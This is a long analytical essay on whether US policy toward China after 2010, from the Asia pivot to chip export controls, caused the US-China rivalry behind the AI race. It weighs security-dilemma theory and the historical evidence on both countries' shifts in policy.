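# Did US policy toward China after 2010 create the rivalry behind the AI race?

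## What exactly is the claim, and what would make it true?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it partly as a matter of national security. Relations were warmer from the 1970s to the mid-2010s, when US administrations followed a policy of engagement, trading with China and drawing it into international institutions. In late 2011 the Obama administration announced a "pivot" to Asia, a shift of diplomatic, military and trade effort toward the region. The US has since imposed export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, and many American officials and executives now describe AI as a race that one of the two countries will win.

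Some writers think the United States largely brought the rivalry with China on itself. Jacobin's *The Bipartisan Origins of the New Cold War* (2024) traces current US policy toward China to the Obama years, when some officials already regarded China as the key military challenge of the future. Michael Brenes and Van Jackson, who discussed their book *The Rivalry Peril* on the Sinica podcast, treat great-power rivalry as a framing that is also a domestic political project, which reshapes budgets and makes dissent suspect. In a Lawfare interview about the 2026 book *The God Test*, the journalist Robert Wright extended the argument to AI, calling the framing of a race with China self-defeating. Others think this gets the history backwards. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, says Washington was "far too slow" to recognise China's revisionist intentions.

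The disputed claim has three steps. First, US policy after 2010 made China hostile. Second, that hostility produced the competition in AI. Third, the AI race therefore resulted from choice and belief, and other choices could have prevented it.

The steps of the argument are less closely connected than the "therefore" implies. Chinese leaders may have turned against the United States for reasons of their own, and their hostility may still have led to a contest over chips. Or American policy may have done everything its critics allege while the AI competition had another source. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes a race among a handful of companies from a race between two superpowers. The companies would presumably compete for customers and investors even if the two governments were on good terms. Belief in a race could also do harm even if China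 had been hostile all along. Two unfriendly governments need not conclude that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will permanently dominate the other.

Even if US policy made China more hostile and hostility produced the AI competition, the competition might have happened without the policy. Suppose the policy raised Chinese hostility from moderate to severe, but moderate hostility would have been enough to start a contest over AI. And even if the policy did cause the rivalry, it does not follow that policymakers could have done better, because every alternative open to them might have had the same result.

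### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is the standard explanation of how a government could create an enemy without wanting one. Herz (1950) introduced the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* to describe the situation of groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group worries that others may attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group new grounds for worry, even if no group wants conquest.

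Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. This is seldom true of people within a country, since a householder who puts bars on the windows doesn't threaten the neighbors. But Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, British ministers saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thinks they were partly right but overlooked what the Germans knew well, that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

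The dilemma is worse when leaders do not understand it. A government that is sure others can see its intentions are peaceful will conclude that anyone who arms in reply must be planning aggression. Jervis's example is Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who said at the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues. If both sides reason like this, each side's reaction confirms the other's fear, in a spiral.

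Two variables determine how severe the problem is. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. A rough measure is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces able to attack. Suppose the amount is fifty cents and the same ratio holds for every later reply. One side spends a dollar, the other restores its safety with fifty cents, the first responds with twenty-five, and their total spending levels off at two dollars. If the ratio is one or more, the replies never shrink and the arms race has no natural end.

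The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can show its intentions by building defensive forces, and an aggressor reveals its own by building offensive ones. Jervis gives this variable more weight because a clear difference between the two kinds of force nearly eliminates the security dilemma, while an advantage for the defence only eases it. Together, the two variables produce four possible situations.

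| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive forces | Doubly dangerous; peaceful states behave like aggressors | Security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| Observers can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

The western Pacific doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Jervis counts oceans among the barriers that help a defender, but ships and tactical aircraft are among the forces he finds hardest to classify as offensive or defensive. The United States also keeps forces close to China's coast to meet its commitments to allies, and forces that protect an ally can threaten the mainland. Jervis describes an older version of this problem. After the United States took the Philippines, neither it nor Japan could protect its own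 territory without compromising the other's defences. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands except Hawaii. Governments have therefore managed a Pacific security dilemma by treaty before, though the solution could not survive Japan's later drive into Southeast Asia.

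### Opposite advice from the same facts

A security dilemma and an ambitious adversary can look alike from outside, but only the first calls for reassurance. Jervis set out two models of how conflicts grow in a 1976 book, and a course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), compares them. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively, and the first decides that its punishment was too mild. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions in the hope of improving the other's behaviour. The other infers weakness, asks for more, and dismisses later warnings, perhaps until it has gone too far to avoid war.

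If Chinese military spending rises after the United States moves more forces into Asia, the spiral model implies that the new forces provoked the spending and that Washington should ease off. The deterrence model implies that the spending reveals an ambition that earlier softness had encouraged, and that Washington should add more forces. Further events may not settle the disagreement, because advocates of firmness can always say that it came too late, and advocates of conciliation can always say that the concessions were too small.

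The handout gives conditions for choosing between the models, but for China they conflict. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong and when the thing conceded adds to its power to take more. The first condition plausibly applies to China and the second to advanced chips. But concessions may be safer, and standing firm more dangerous, when the other state sincerely regards its demands as legitimate, as Beijing appears to do over Taiwan. The handout also lists the possibility that neither threats nor concessions would have worked, which supporters of either model have reason to dislike.

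Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare separates spirals driven by misperception from tragic ones that arise from security competition itself. The distinction matters for blame. Better understanding could stop a spiral of misperception, but it may do little for two governments that read each other correctly and still fear what the other could do later.

### If one side wants change

A pure security dilemma requires two status quo powers, states content to keep what they have. *Racing toward Tragedy?* (Liff and Ikenberry, 2014) includes this requirement in its definition. The situation is tragic because each side fears an attack the other does not intend. If both could prove their intentions, they would stop arming. But if one is a revisionist power, which wants to change borders, rules or rank, proof of its intentions would confirm its rival's fear, and restraint by the rival might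 give it an opening. The two would then have a real conflict of interest, which reassurance could not remove.

This means we cannot infer that a gentler US policy would have kept the peace. US policy may still bear some responsibility, because threats can widen a revisionist state's aims or lead it to pursue them sooner.

Sorting states into the two kinds is harder than defining them. Liff and Ikenberry cite the political scientist Randall Schweller, who defines revisionist states as those that value what they covet more than what they have and will use force to get it. They also cite Robert Gilpin, who defines them as states that seek to change the rules of diplomacy, security arrangements and the hierarchy of prestige. A China that wanted a higher rank but would not fight for it would fit Gilpin's definition but not Schweller's. Liff and Ikenberry also point out that China has held its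 claims in the South and East China Seas for decades but has only recently gained the capacity to press them. Its neighbours can therefore see aggression in what Beijing regards as finally defending an old position.

Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, adds that few states are fully satisfied, and that the useful question is how much risk a state will run to change things. He also shows that a motive that looks offensive can have a defensive one behind it. According to recent scholarship, Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to press the United States over West Berlin, but he wanted that pressure largely to keep West Germany without nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which looks defensive. Chinese aims over Taiwan can be traced back in the same way.

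Even Van Jackson, a critic of US policy who worked in Obama's Pentagon, shares these doubts. In *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* (Security in Context, 2023), he urges each government to ask how far the other is reacting to it. But he worries about whether either has defensive intentions at all, and thinks there is good reason to suspect the United States is a revisionist power too.

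### What belief would have to do

The final link of the chain mentions belief as well as choice, and critics of the AI race often speak of a self-fulfilling prophecy here. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* applies the phrase to American lobbying about China, because Chinese leaders hear the lobbying too and may come to accept its premise. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) defines the term more strictly, as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a new way, which then makes the belief true. In Merton's parable, a sound bank fails because its depositors hear that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. Merton also mentions two nations whose representatives think war is inevitable and counter each other's moves until the expectation helps to produce the war.

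Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, defines this more precisely with two criteria. First, the belief must cause behaviour that makes it true, so that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Second, at least some of the people involved must misread the sequence of events and take the outcome as proof that they were right from the start. Biggs allows the initial belief to be arbitrary as well as false, since there may be no fact about what the other party was like before anyone acted on the belief.

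For the AI race to be a self-fulfilling prophecy, American officials would have to act on a belief that China is racing to superintelligence, their acts would have to push China into such a race, and they would then have to cite the Chinese effort as vindication. The prophecy fails if China was already racing, or if the belief did not drive what officials did. Biggs raises the second difficulty about one of Merton's own cases, the denial of schooling to Black Americans, where a professed belief in their inferiority may have been a rationalisation for hatred. Something similar could be true in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that some who tell the story are true believers and that others want government contracts or looser regulation. Changing a lobbyist's private view of China would have little effect, but changing the view of a persuaded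 official might have a large one, especially if the official accepts the idea of what Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called a "decisive strategic advantage", which the Lowy Institute explains as a technological lead sufficient for complete world domination.

A security dilemma can thus exist without a self-fulfilling prophecy, since two states may fear each other on reasonable grounds without either holding a false belief. Jervis (2001) calls the hardest cases "deep" security dilemmas. In these, both sides would be satisfied with security, but shifting power, technology or incompatible social systems prevent them from getting it, and there is no missed opportunity for radically better relations.

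### Three senses of "created"

Much of the disagreement over whether US policy "created" the rivalry comes from the verb's different meanings. It can mean that the policy was a necessary cause, so that no serious rivalry would have arisen without it. It can mean that the policy aggravated a rivalry that was coming anyway. Or it can mean that the policy determined the rivalry's timing or form, so that two countries bound to quarrel over islands and trade did so sooner, or came to quarrel over chips and AI as well. Evidence that the policy affected timing or form is not evidence that it was necessary. Jervis (2001) notes that the Cold War may have been overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient on its own. If the same is true of the rivalry between the United States and China, American policy could have had large effects without being necessary.

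The order of events is the easiest thing to check, but it can rule out more than it can establish. A Chinese policy already under way before the pivot cannot have been a response to it. Showing that US policy aggravated the rivalry requires evidence that Chinese behaviour changed beyond the existing trend, and showing that it shaped the rivalry's form requires matching particular Chinese programmes with the American measures that came before them.

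Motive is harder to establish. Jervis (2001) observes that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, so historians need documents that show what leaders feared and whether they would have welcomed a settlement. Even candid remarks may not be enough. Khrushchev privately called it a stupidity that Soviet policy had driven Turkey and Iran toward the West, but he never said whether Moscow should have wanted less or only asked more politely. The Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov's remark to an American reporter in 1946, that Western concessions would bring further demands, is more useful because it addresses how Moscow would have responded to a different Western policy. Scholars have no open archive for recent Chinese decisions and must rely on speeches, official texts and interviews. These sources can support a claim that American pressure made things worse, but they will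 rarely show that nothing else would have done so.

Comparing cases can provide some of the evidence that the documents lack. Merton argued that Black workers broke strikes because unions excluded them, and his evidence was that strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted them. There is only one US-China relationship, but we can look at how Beijing treated countries that had not hardened their policies toward it, or how other rising powers got along with rivals that accommodated them. If rivalry developed in those cases too, that would weaken the claim that US policy was necessary for the rivalry with China, but the claim that it made the rivalry worse may still hold.

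Finally, anyone who says the rivalry was avoidable must describe the policy that would have avoided it. "Less hostility" is too vague. The alternative must be one that officials could have adopted, and its defender must say what China would have done in return. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can reveal benign motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has the advantage, so reassurance is usually risky. The claim that US policy was necessary for the rivalry requires an alternative that would have kept the whole relationship from turning hostile. The claim that it made the rivalry worse requires only a milder version of the same policy. For the claim that it shaped the rivalry's form, the alternative could be a United States that opposed China at sea but left the chip trade alone.

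## What did the United States change after 2010, and how much of it was new?

Clinton (2011), then secretary of state, argued in *America's Pacific Century* that the United States should put much more diplomatic, economic and military effort into the Asia-Pacific as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. The article became the founding text of the pivot. It lists six lines of action: stronger alliances, closer work with emerging powers (including China), a larger role in regional institutions, more trade, a more widely spread military presence, and support for democracy and human rights.

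The article's passage on China is friendlier than the pivot's reputation suggests. Clinton rejected both the American view that China's progress is a threat and the Chinese suspicion that the United States wants to constrain China's growth. She counted the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, talks between senior officials of the two governments that began in 2009, as part of the policy. But she also meant to "secure and sustain our global leadership" and to embed relations with China in a network of American alliances. Even Chinese officials who believed all her reassurances could see from the article that Washington intended to remain the leading power in Asia.

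### The parts of the pivot

In November 2011 President Obama and the Australian prime minister, Julia Gillard, announced that US Marines would train in rotation at Darwin, on Australia's northern coast. About 250 came in the first year, and the rotation reached its planned size of 2,500 only in 2019. A force that size would make little difference in a war with China. Silove's *The Pivot before the Pivot* (2016), the most detailed history of American strategy in Asia in these years, explains that the rotation's main purpose was joint training, and the first contingent exercised with Thai, Malaysian and Indonesian troops as well as Australians. The United States also arranged to rotate up to four littoral combat ships, small vessels that can work in shallow water, through Singapore. Critics doubted that these ships would survive a major war, but they were well suited to working with Southeast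 Asian navies. The first arrived in April 2013.

In January 2012 the Pentagon published strategic guidance that made a "rebalance" toward the Asia-Pacific official defence policy. The administration had come to prefer that word because "pivot" raised expectations in Asia and alarmed allies elsewhere. In June the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, promised that 60% of the navy would be in the Pacific by 2020, which the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, described as a rise from 50%. Silove estimates that the plan added only about 5% to what the navy had already moved, since the Pacific had gained an aircraft carrier and most of the attack submarines before Panetta spoke. The navy later met the target.

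AirSea Battle bears more directly on the security dilemma than any of these deployments. It was a concept for fighting an enemy that uses missiles and sensors to keep American forces at a distance, and the Pentagon made it public in 2010, more than a year before Clinton's article. Officials insisted that it was not about China, but the think tank that developed it named the PLA as the chief concern. In the opening phase of a war, American forces would try to blind the enemy by attacking its command networks and surveillance systems, while submarines and stealth bombers struck targets deep inside its territory. Americans could sincerely call the aim defensive, since it was to keep access to the western Pacific, but the means included strikes on the Chinese mainland. This created the problem Jervis described, in which an observer cannot classify forces as offensive or defensive.

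The concept had some practical effect. The services tested it in their 2012 war games, and the air force and navy used it in their six-year spending plans. Excluding war funding, the army's budget fell by 18% after 2010, the air force's by 15% and the navy's by 10%. In 2015 the Pentagon renamed the concept and looked for a role for the army in it. Silove accepts that this weakened it.

The economic part of the pivot was the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among twelve countries, including Japan but not China. The Bush administration had joined the talks in February 2008. Some critics in China and the West saw a Pacific trade bloc without China as containment. David Loevinger, who coordinated China policy at the Treasury, told Silove that American officials kept China out of the negotiations because it would have diluted the terms. He said they would have let China join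 later, though most doubted it would accept such demanding rules.

Obama's officials never agreed on how far to present the agreement as a move against China. Michael Froman, who negotiated it as US trade representative, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that the administration was divided and therefore avoided the geopolitical argument, though Obama said in 2015 that the United States should not let countries like China write the rules of the global economy. By the time the twelve governments signed in February 2016, the agreement had become an issue in the presidential election, and Clinton, who had championed it, had come out against it. Donald Trump withdrew in January 2017, before Congress had voted, so the largest economic measure of the pivot never took effect for the United States.

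### A build-up that began earlier

Silove argues that the United States had been shifting toward Asia since about 2004, and that Obama's pivot extended this policy and belatedly named it. She drew on the personal archive of Donald Rumsfeld, George W. Bush's first defence secretary, and more than fifty interviews with officials of both administrations.

The idea came from a classified strategy review that Rumsfeld commissioned in 2001 from Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Marshall had learned in the mid-1990s of a Chinese programme that would make American aircraft carriers vulnerable. His review proposed to "dissuade" potential competitors, above all China, from challenging American forces by keeping such a large lead in air power, sea control, space and unmanned systems that competing would be too expensive. On the morning of September 11, 2001, Rumsfeld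 asked an aide for a publishable version but never got a reply. The investment programme stalled after that day's attacks.

Rumsfeld's planners then pursued the same goal by moving forces. In 2004 they completed a review of American bases and deployments worldwide, which Rumsfeld described to Silove as shifting weight from Western Europe to Asia. From that year the air force kept six bombers on Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific. The navy had three attack submarines there by 2007, and by 2009 about 60% of its attack submarines were in the Pacific. The extra aircraft carrier, which the navy had decided on in 2007, reached San Diego in April 2010.

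American diplomacy followed a similar course. Since the Korean War, each ally in Asia had dealt mainly with Washington, an arrangement called hub and spokes. Bush's officials wanted the allies and partners to work with one another as well. With American encouragement, Japan signed a security declaration with Australia in 2007 and a defence agreement with India in 2008, and India and Australia signed their own declaration in 2009. The United States also backed a Japanese proposal for a four-way dialogue with Australia and India. This first version of the Quad began in 2007 and soon collapsed because Australia worried about alienating China. Michael Green, who led the drafting of an Asia strategy on Bush's National Security Council staff, recalled that the planners wanted a network that would dissuade China "without creating a security dilemma or two blocs in the region". If Green remembered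 correctly, some of the policy's designers worried about the danger that critics later accused Washington of ignoring.

Bush's officials also kept the policy quiet. They gave few briefings and did not describe the build-ups in Guam, Alaska and Hawaii as parts of one plan. Rumsfeld told Silove that the planners wanted to avoid shaking allies' confidence or agitating China, and that Obama's team made a mistake in announcing the policy.

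Some of this testimony should be treated with caution, because Silove interviewed most of these officials around or after the time of the pivot, when former Bush administration officials had a reason to claim the idea as theirs. But the archive also contains documents from the time, including an April 2002 memo in which Rumsfeld asked how to have fewer forces in Europe and more in Asia, and the submarine numbers do not depend on anyone's memory. The evidence about purpose is weaker. The 2004 review also dealt with terrorism and North Korea, and it did not define success with China. Silove infers that the aim was to preserve American superiority in the region.

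If she is right, the change in 2011 was mainly the announcement. The real additions were the agreement with Australia, some surface ships and more attention to Southeast Asia. Obama's officials seem to have seen it similarly. Clinton described a "quiet effort" already under way. Richard Fontaine, who co-wrote a critical history of the pivot, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Pivot to Asia, With Robert D. Blackwill and Richard Fontaine* that those involved thought they were summarising what the administration had done so far.

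In March 2012 the Congressional Research Service warned in *Pivot to the Pacific* that a widespread belief that the policy targeted China could strengthen hard-liners in Beijing. A critic of US policy could therefore argue that the announcement itself still did harm. The critic could also argue that China had been reacting to the deployments since 2004. Silove herself points out that Chinese actions look more bellicose to someone who believes the United States had done little. This second argument would date the American share of the blame earlier and possibly make it larger, but it gives up 2011 as the starting point.

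Silove denies that any of this was containment, which she defines as slowing a rival's growth, usually by encircling it with an alliance, isolating it economically and diplomatically, and resisting its influence in the rest of the world. Marshall's review assumed that China would rise, and the United States expanded its talks with Beijing while expanding its forces. In her account, Washington tried to match China's growing power by adding to its own and its allies'. The two countries' interests still conflicted, because China might not accept permanent American superiority in Asia even if officials explained it tactfully.

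### The complaint that the pivot was too weak

Blackwill and Fontaine (2024) argue in *The U.S. Pivot to Asia and American Grand Strategy* that the pivot was a good idea that successive administrations failed to carry out. The essay is an excerpt from their book *Lost Decade*, whose title refers to the years from 2011 to 2021. At the book's launch, Blackwill ranked the failure among the three worst American foreign policy mistakes since 1945, along with the 1965 escalation in Vietnam and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He has a stake in this judgment because, as Bush's ambassador to India, he helped design the opening to Delhi, which Silove treats as part of the earlier shift.

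Blackwill and Fontaine base their case largely on resources. The Budget Control Act of 2011 and the automatic cuts that followed took $500 billion out of the defence budget. Ending the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan was supposed to free forces for Asia, but American troops returned to Iraq to fight the Islamic State, and the last ones did not leave Afghanistan until 2021. Fontaine said the new Marines in Darwin did not raise the total in the region, because the number in Okinawa fell. In Manea's *Interview with Robert Blackwill and Richard Fontaine* (2024), Blackwill said American force levels in Asia, Europe and the Middle East were broadly the same as in 2011.

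Fontaine also explained there that the 60% target meant less than it seemed to because the navy was shrinking, so a larger share only protected Asia from a cut. Sixty percent of 250 ships is 150, the same as half of 300. Twenty years earlier, China had about 150 fewer ships than the United States, and he expected it to have over 150 more within a few years. Ship counts leave out size and quality, in which the American fleet had a large advantage, but the trend is clear. Blackwill and Fontaine report in *How the United States Can Effectively Pivot to Asia* that even in 2024, less than 9% of a $95 billion security spending bill went to the Asia-Pacific.

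Froman, who took part in the pivot, told the two authors that it had felt more meaningful than they allowed, at least in its first years. Fontaine rejects Silove's thesis and says there was no pivot under Bush, not least because of the wars that followed the September 11 attacks.

Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Silove asks what the United States planned and did, and says she has not assessed the effect on the balance of power. Blackwill and Fontaine ask whether Washington moved enough from other regions to keep pace with China. Six bombers on Guam are therefore a real change by her standard but almost nothing by theirs. The United States seems to have strengthened its position in Asia from 2004, but by less than its announcements implied and by far less than China did.

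A policy can be too weak to hold a balance of power and still frighten the country it concerns, particularly if that country's officials expect more to come. The pivot's weakness therefore doesn't prove that it could not have provoked anyone, although critics of the original claim sometimes argue that it does. A loud announcement backed by modest forces may even be the worst combination, since it gives a rival a reason to arm without much reason to hold back. The weakness does show that a Chinese response proportionate to the actual deployments would have been small.

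### From rebalance to competition

Xi Jinping, who became Communist Party leader in November 2012, tested how much room Washington would make for a stronger China when he proposed a "new type of great power relations", which he urged Obama to accept at a summit in California in June 2013. Under the proposal, the two countries would avoid confrontation, respect each other's core interests and cooperate for mutual benefit. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, at first adopted a version of the phrase. The administration later stopped using it, largely because it worried that respecting China's "core interests" would commit the United States to Chinese positions on Taiwan and disputed waters. Xi had not offered concessions that would have shown what the proposal was worth, which weakens the case that Washington missed an opening.

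It is harder to defend the American response to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender that Xi proposed in October 2013. American officials questioned its lending standards and urged allies to stay out. Britain decided to join in March 2015, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea soon did the same, though Japan did not. This episode fits poorly with Silove's finding that the United States made little effort to resist China's growing influence in Africa, Latin America and Central Asia, since Washington tried unsuccessfully to limit support for an Asian bank that threatened nobody's security.

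The Trump administration then changed the stated premise of China policy. Its National Security Strategy of December 2017 called China a revisionist power that wanted to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific, and said the hopes behind engagement had mostly proved false. Blackwill approves of this change but told the Council on Foreign Relations that the administration did not move resources to match it. When making cuts, Trump's officials mainly tried to leave the navy in Asia until last.

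US trade policy changed in substance as well as rhetoric. In July 2018 the United States put a 25% tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods, citing forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft. China retaliated, and by late 2019 American tariffs covered most of what the United States bought from China. A truce in January 2020 left most of them in place, and China promised to buy $200 billion more in American exports over two years. Joe Biden kept the tariffs and in 2024 raised some of them to 100%, including the one on electric cars. After Trump returned to office, the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% in April 2025 before another truce lowered it the next month.

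Biden's administration did more with alliances. Officials from the four Quad countries had resumed meeting in 2017, and Biden raised the talks to the level of national leaders in March 2021. That September, the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, under a pact called AUKUS. Both steps resemble the network that Bush's planners had in mind in 2004, but with firmer commitments. Blackwill supported them but conceded at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States had fallen so far behind that it had to move fast, and that its rapid initiatives looked provocative to China. In October 2022, the Commerce Department announced broad controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. Five days later, the National Security Strategy described China as the only competitor with both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly,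 the power to do it.

### Whether the break came in 2011 or 2017

US military deployments changed gradually, in a build-up that began around 2004 and continued, with interruptions, under four presidents. The larger change, in declared aims and economic policy, came in 2017 and 2018. In 2011 Clinton wrote that "a thriving China is good for America", and the Obama administration was negotiating a trade agreement that it said China might one day join. By 2018 the Trump administration had declared engagement a failure and begun a trade war. As Fontaine told Manea, Biden's China policy was much closer to Trump's than to Obama's, although Biden and many of his officials had served under Obama.

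Silove's definition of containment requires economic denial, which American policy up to 2014 lacked. The 2018 tariffs fit the definition only partly, since Trump used them to bargain for Chinese purchases of American goods, which Fontaine described as Trump's top priority with China. The 2022 chip controls fit it better, because they withheld technology that China wanted in order to advance.

Dating the break to 2017 weakens the claim that the pivot made China hostile. Xi had led the country for five years by then, so what he did in those years could not have been a response to the sharpest American turn. The later date better supports the claim that US policy gave the rivalry its form, because the Trump and Biden administrations chose to impose tariffs and technology controls. Stationing Marines in Darwin and submarines at Guam had not committed the United States to either.

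## Had China already changed course before the pivot?

Many China specialists thought at the time that China had already changed course before the pivot. Shambaugh (2011), in *Coping with a Conflicted China*, expected people to remember 2009 and 2010 as the years when China became hard to deal with. Thomas Christensen, who had handled China policy in the Bush administration, gave examples of this behavior in Brookings' *The Advantages of an Assertive China* (2011). In 2009 Chinese ships harassed the *Impeccable*, an unarmed US Navy ship, in international waters off China's coast. In July 2010 the Chinese foreign minister warned Southeast Asian governments not to work with outside powers on their territorial disputes with Beijing.

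If China had changed course by 2010, it could not have been responding to the pivot. But Silove dates an earlier US build-up to 2004, so only a Chinese decision made before then would predate both. Scholars have looked for the change in party documents, specific diplomatic disputes and records of China's actions at sea. They disagree about when it came, and some doubt that there was a general change.

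### Hu Jintao's revision of Deng

In *The long game*, Doshi (2021) argues that since the end of the Cold War China has had a strategy to displace the United States, and has changed it twice. From 1989 to 2008 Beijing quietly tried to blunt American power over China. From 2008 to 2016 it tried to build a dominant position of its own in Asia, and since then it has pursued both aims worldwide. Doshi thinks each strategy began when events changed how Chinese leaders saw American power and the threat it posed. The Tiananmen crackdown, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made the United States look more dangerous to them. The 2008 financial crisis, and later Brexit and Donald Trump's election in 2016, made it look weaker.

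The main evidence for the 2008 change is a speech given in 2009 by Hu Jintao, who led China before Xi Jinping. As the Cold War ended, Deng Xiaoping had advised his successors to follow *tao guang yang hui*, usually translated as "hide capabilities and bide time". China would keep a low profile, avoid conflict with the United States and give its neighbours no reason to combine against it. *Hu's to blame for China's foreign assertiveness?* (Brookings, 2019), an earlier article by Doshi, argues that Hu departed from this advice when he told a conference of Chinese ambassadors that the country should "actively accomplish something". Party texts treat keeping a low profile and accomplishing something as opposites, so a leader who stresses one plays down the other. Hu also called for a firmer line on territory. In the same year the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, reportedly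 approved work to turn an unfinished Soviet ship into China's first aircraft carrier.

If Doshi is right about the triggers, they have opposite implications for American policy. The first strategy began out of fear, as the spiral model would predict, and reassurance might have softened it. The second began when the United States looked weak, which fits the deterrence model, and a gentler American policy in 2009 could have encouraged it. Doshi expects concessions and reassurance to have little effect on what he considers a settled party consensus.

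Doshi collects memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials, and traces the wording of official formulas through them. The party ranks these formulas, with the "line" highest, then the "guideline", then the "policy", and a new wording high in the ranking implies that the leaders agreed on it. Mastro (2022), reviewing the book, notes that intentions are notoriously hard to assess and that Doshi therefore also looks for evidence in security institutions and in China's behaviour. He has a good argument for reading the 2009 speech as more than rhetoric. Deng, Jiang Zemin and Hu had all said that the low profile depended on the international balance of power, which implied that it would one day end.

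Even so, the method relies heavily on small changes of phrasing. A report from the time, the Jamestown Foundation's *China's 11th Ambassadorial Conference Signals Continuity and Change in Foreign Policy*, describes Hu as paying tribute to Deng's legacy while hinting at updates. Other texts suggest continuity. In December 2010 the leadership authorised a major essay by Dai Bingguo, the state councillor in charge of foreign policy, which reaffirmed Deng's principles. Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, takes this as a sign that the leadership had made no fundamental decision to alter China's foreign policy. He adds that Chinese think tanks were still debating in 2009 and 2010 whether American power had declined, and that he found no evidence Hu, Xi or Dai had concluded it had.

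Doshi could reply that the party always presents a departure from Deng as loyalty to Deng. That may well be true, but then no reaffirmation of the old line could count as evidence against his thesis. Some of his own examples also come too early to fit the thesis. Hu was worrying about China's sea lanes in 2003 and gave the navy "new historic missions" far from shore in 2004, years before the financial crisis. These examples suggest a gradual change that the crisis may have sped up.

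### Seven disputes in 2009 and 2010

Johnston asks whether China's conduct changed, and complains that most people who called it "assertive" never defined the word. He defines diplomacy as assertive when it explicitly threatens another party with clearly worse consequences than before. He then compares the seven episodes commentators cited most often to China's earlier statements and actions.

Jerdén (2014), in *The Assertive China Narrative*, re-scored Johnston's cases by a stricter rule. Under this rule, a policy has changed only if a government handles a situation differently from how it handled, or would have handled, a similar one earlier, so an unusual response to an unusual event does not count.

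| Episode | Johnston's verdict, 2013 | Jerdén's re-scoring, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen climate summit, December 2009 | No change; China had resisted emissions ceilings and strict monitoring since the early 1990s | No change |
| US arms sales to Taiwan, January 2010 | Usual protests, with a new threat to punish American companies | Change of degree |
| Dalai Lama's visit to Washington, February 2010 | Slightly milder than in 2007 | No change |
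| South China Sea as a "core interest", March 2010 | Report probably false, though China did become more assertive in these waters | No change |
| US aircraft carrier in the Yellow Sea, July 2010 | A general took a hard line and the Foreign Ministry followed | Unclear |
| Japan's arrest of a Chinese trawler captain, September 2010 | Probably a predictable reaction to an unexpected event | Unclear |
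| North Korea's shelling of a South Korean island, November 2010 | Old policy, less acceptable to others in new circumstances | Unclear |

The "core interest" story shows how weak some of the evidence was. In April 2010 the *New York Times* reported, from one unnamed American official, that China had put the South China Sea on a par with Taiwan and Tibet. This would have meant Beijing no longer considered its claims there negotiable. But Jeffrey Bader, one of the two Americans at the meeting where this was supposedly said, later wrote that no Chinese official had said it. By then the story had spread widely, and Johnston traces at least 36% of later American media coverage of the supposed claim to that one article. China's Foreign Ministry was slow to correct it, partly because an open denial might have angered nationalists at home.

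The trawler dispute is harder to judge. Commentators accused China of punishing Japan with an embargo on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. Johnston checked Japanese customs figures for six categories of rare earths at the four main ports, or 24 figures a month. A strict embargo should have lowered nearly all of them. But 46% rose from August to September, and 17% rose in October, when the effect of an embargo that reportedly began on September 21 should have been clear. He concludes that if Chinese leaders ordered an embargo, it was very uneven. Still, more than four-fifths of the figures did not rise in October, so a partial or informal slowdown remains possible.

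Johnston argues more broadly that people had forgotten China's earlier behavior. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, China held the plane's crew for more than a week to extract an apology. References to sovereignty in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, rose in 2009 and 2010 but stayed below the levels that followed crises in 1996, 1999, 2001 and 2005. Commentators also overlooked China's cooperation. In 2010 it voted with the United States 98% of the time in the UN Security Council and supported tougher sanctions on Iran.

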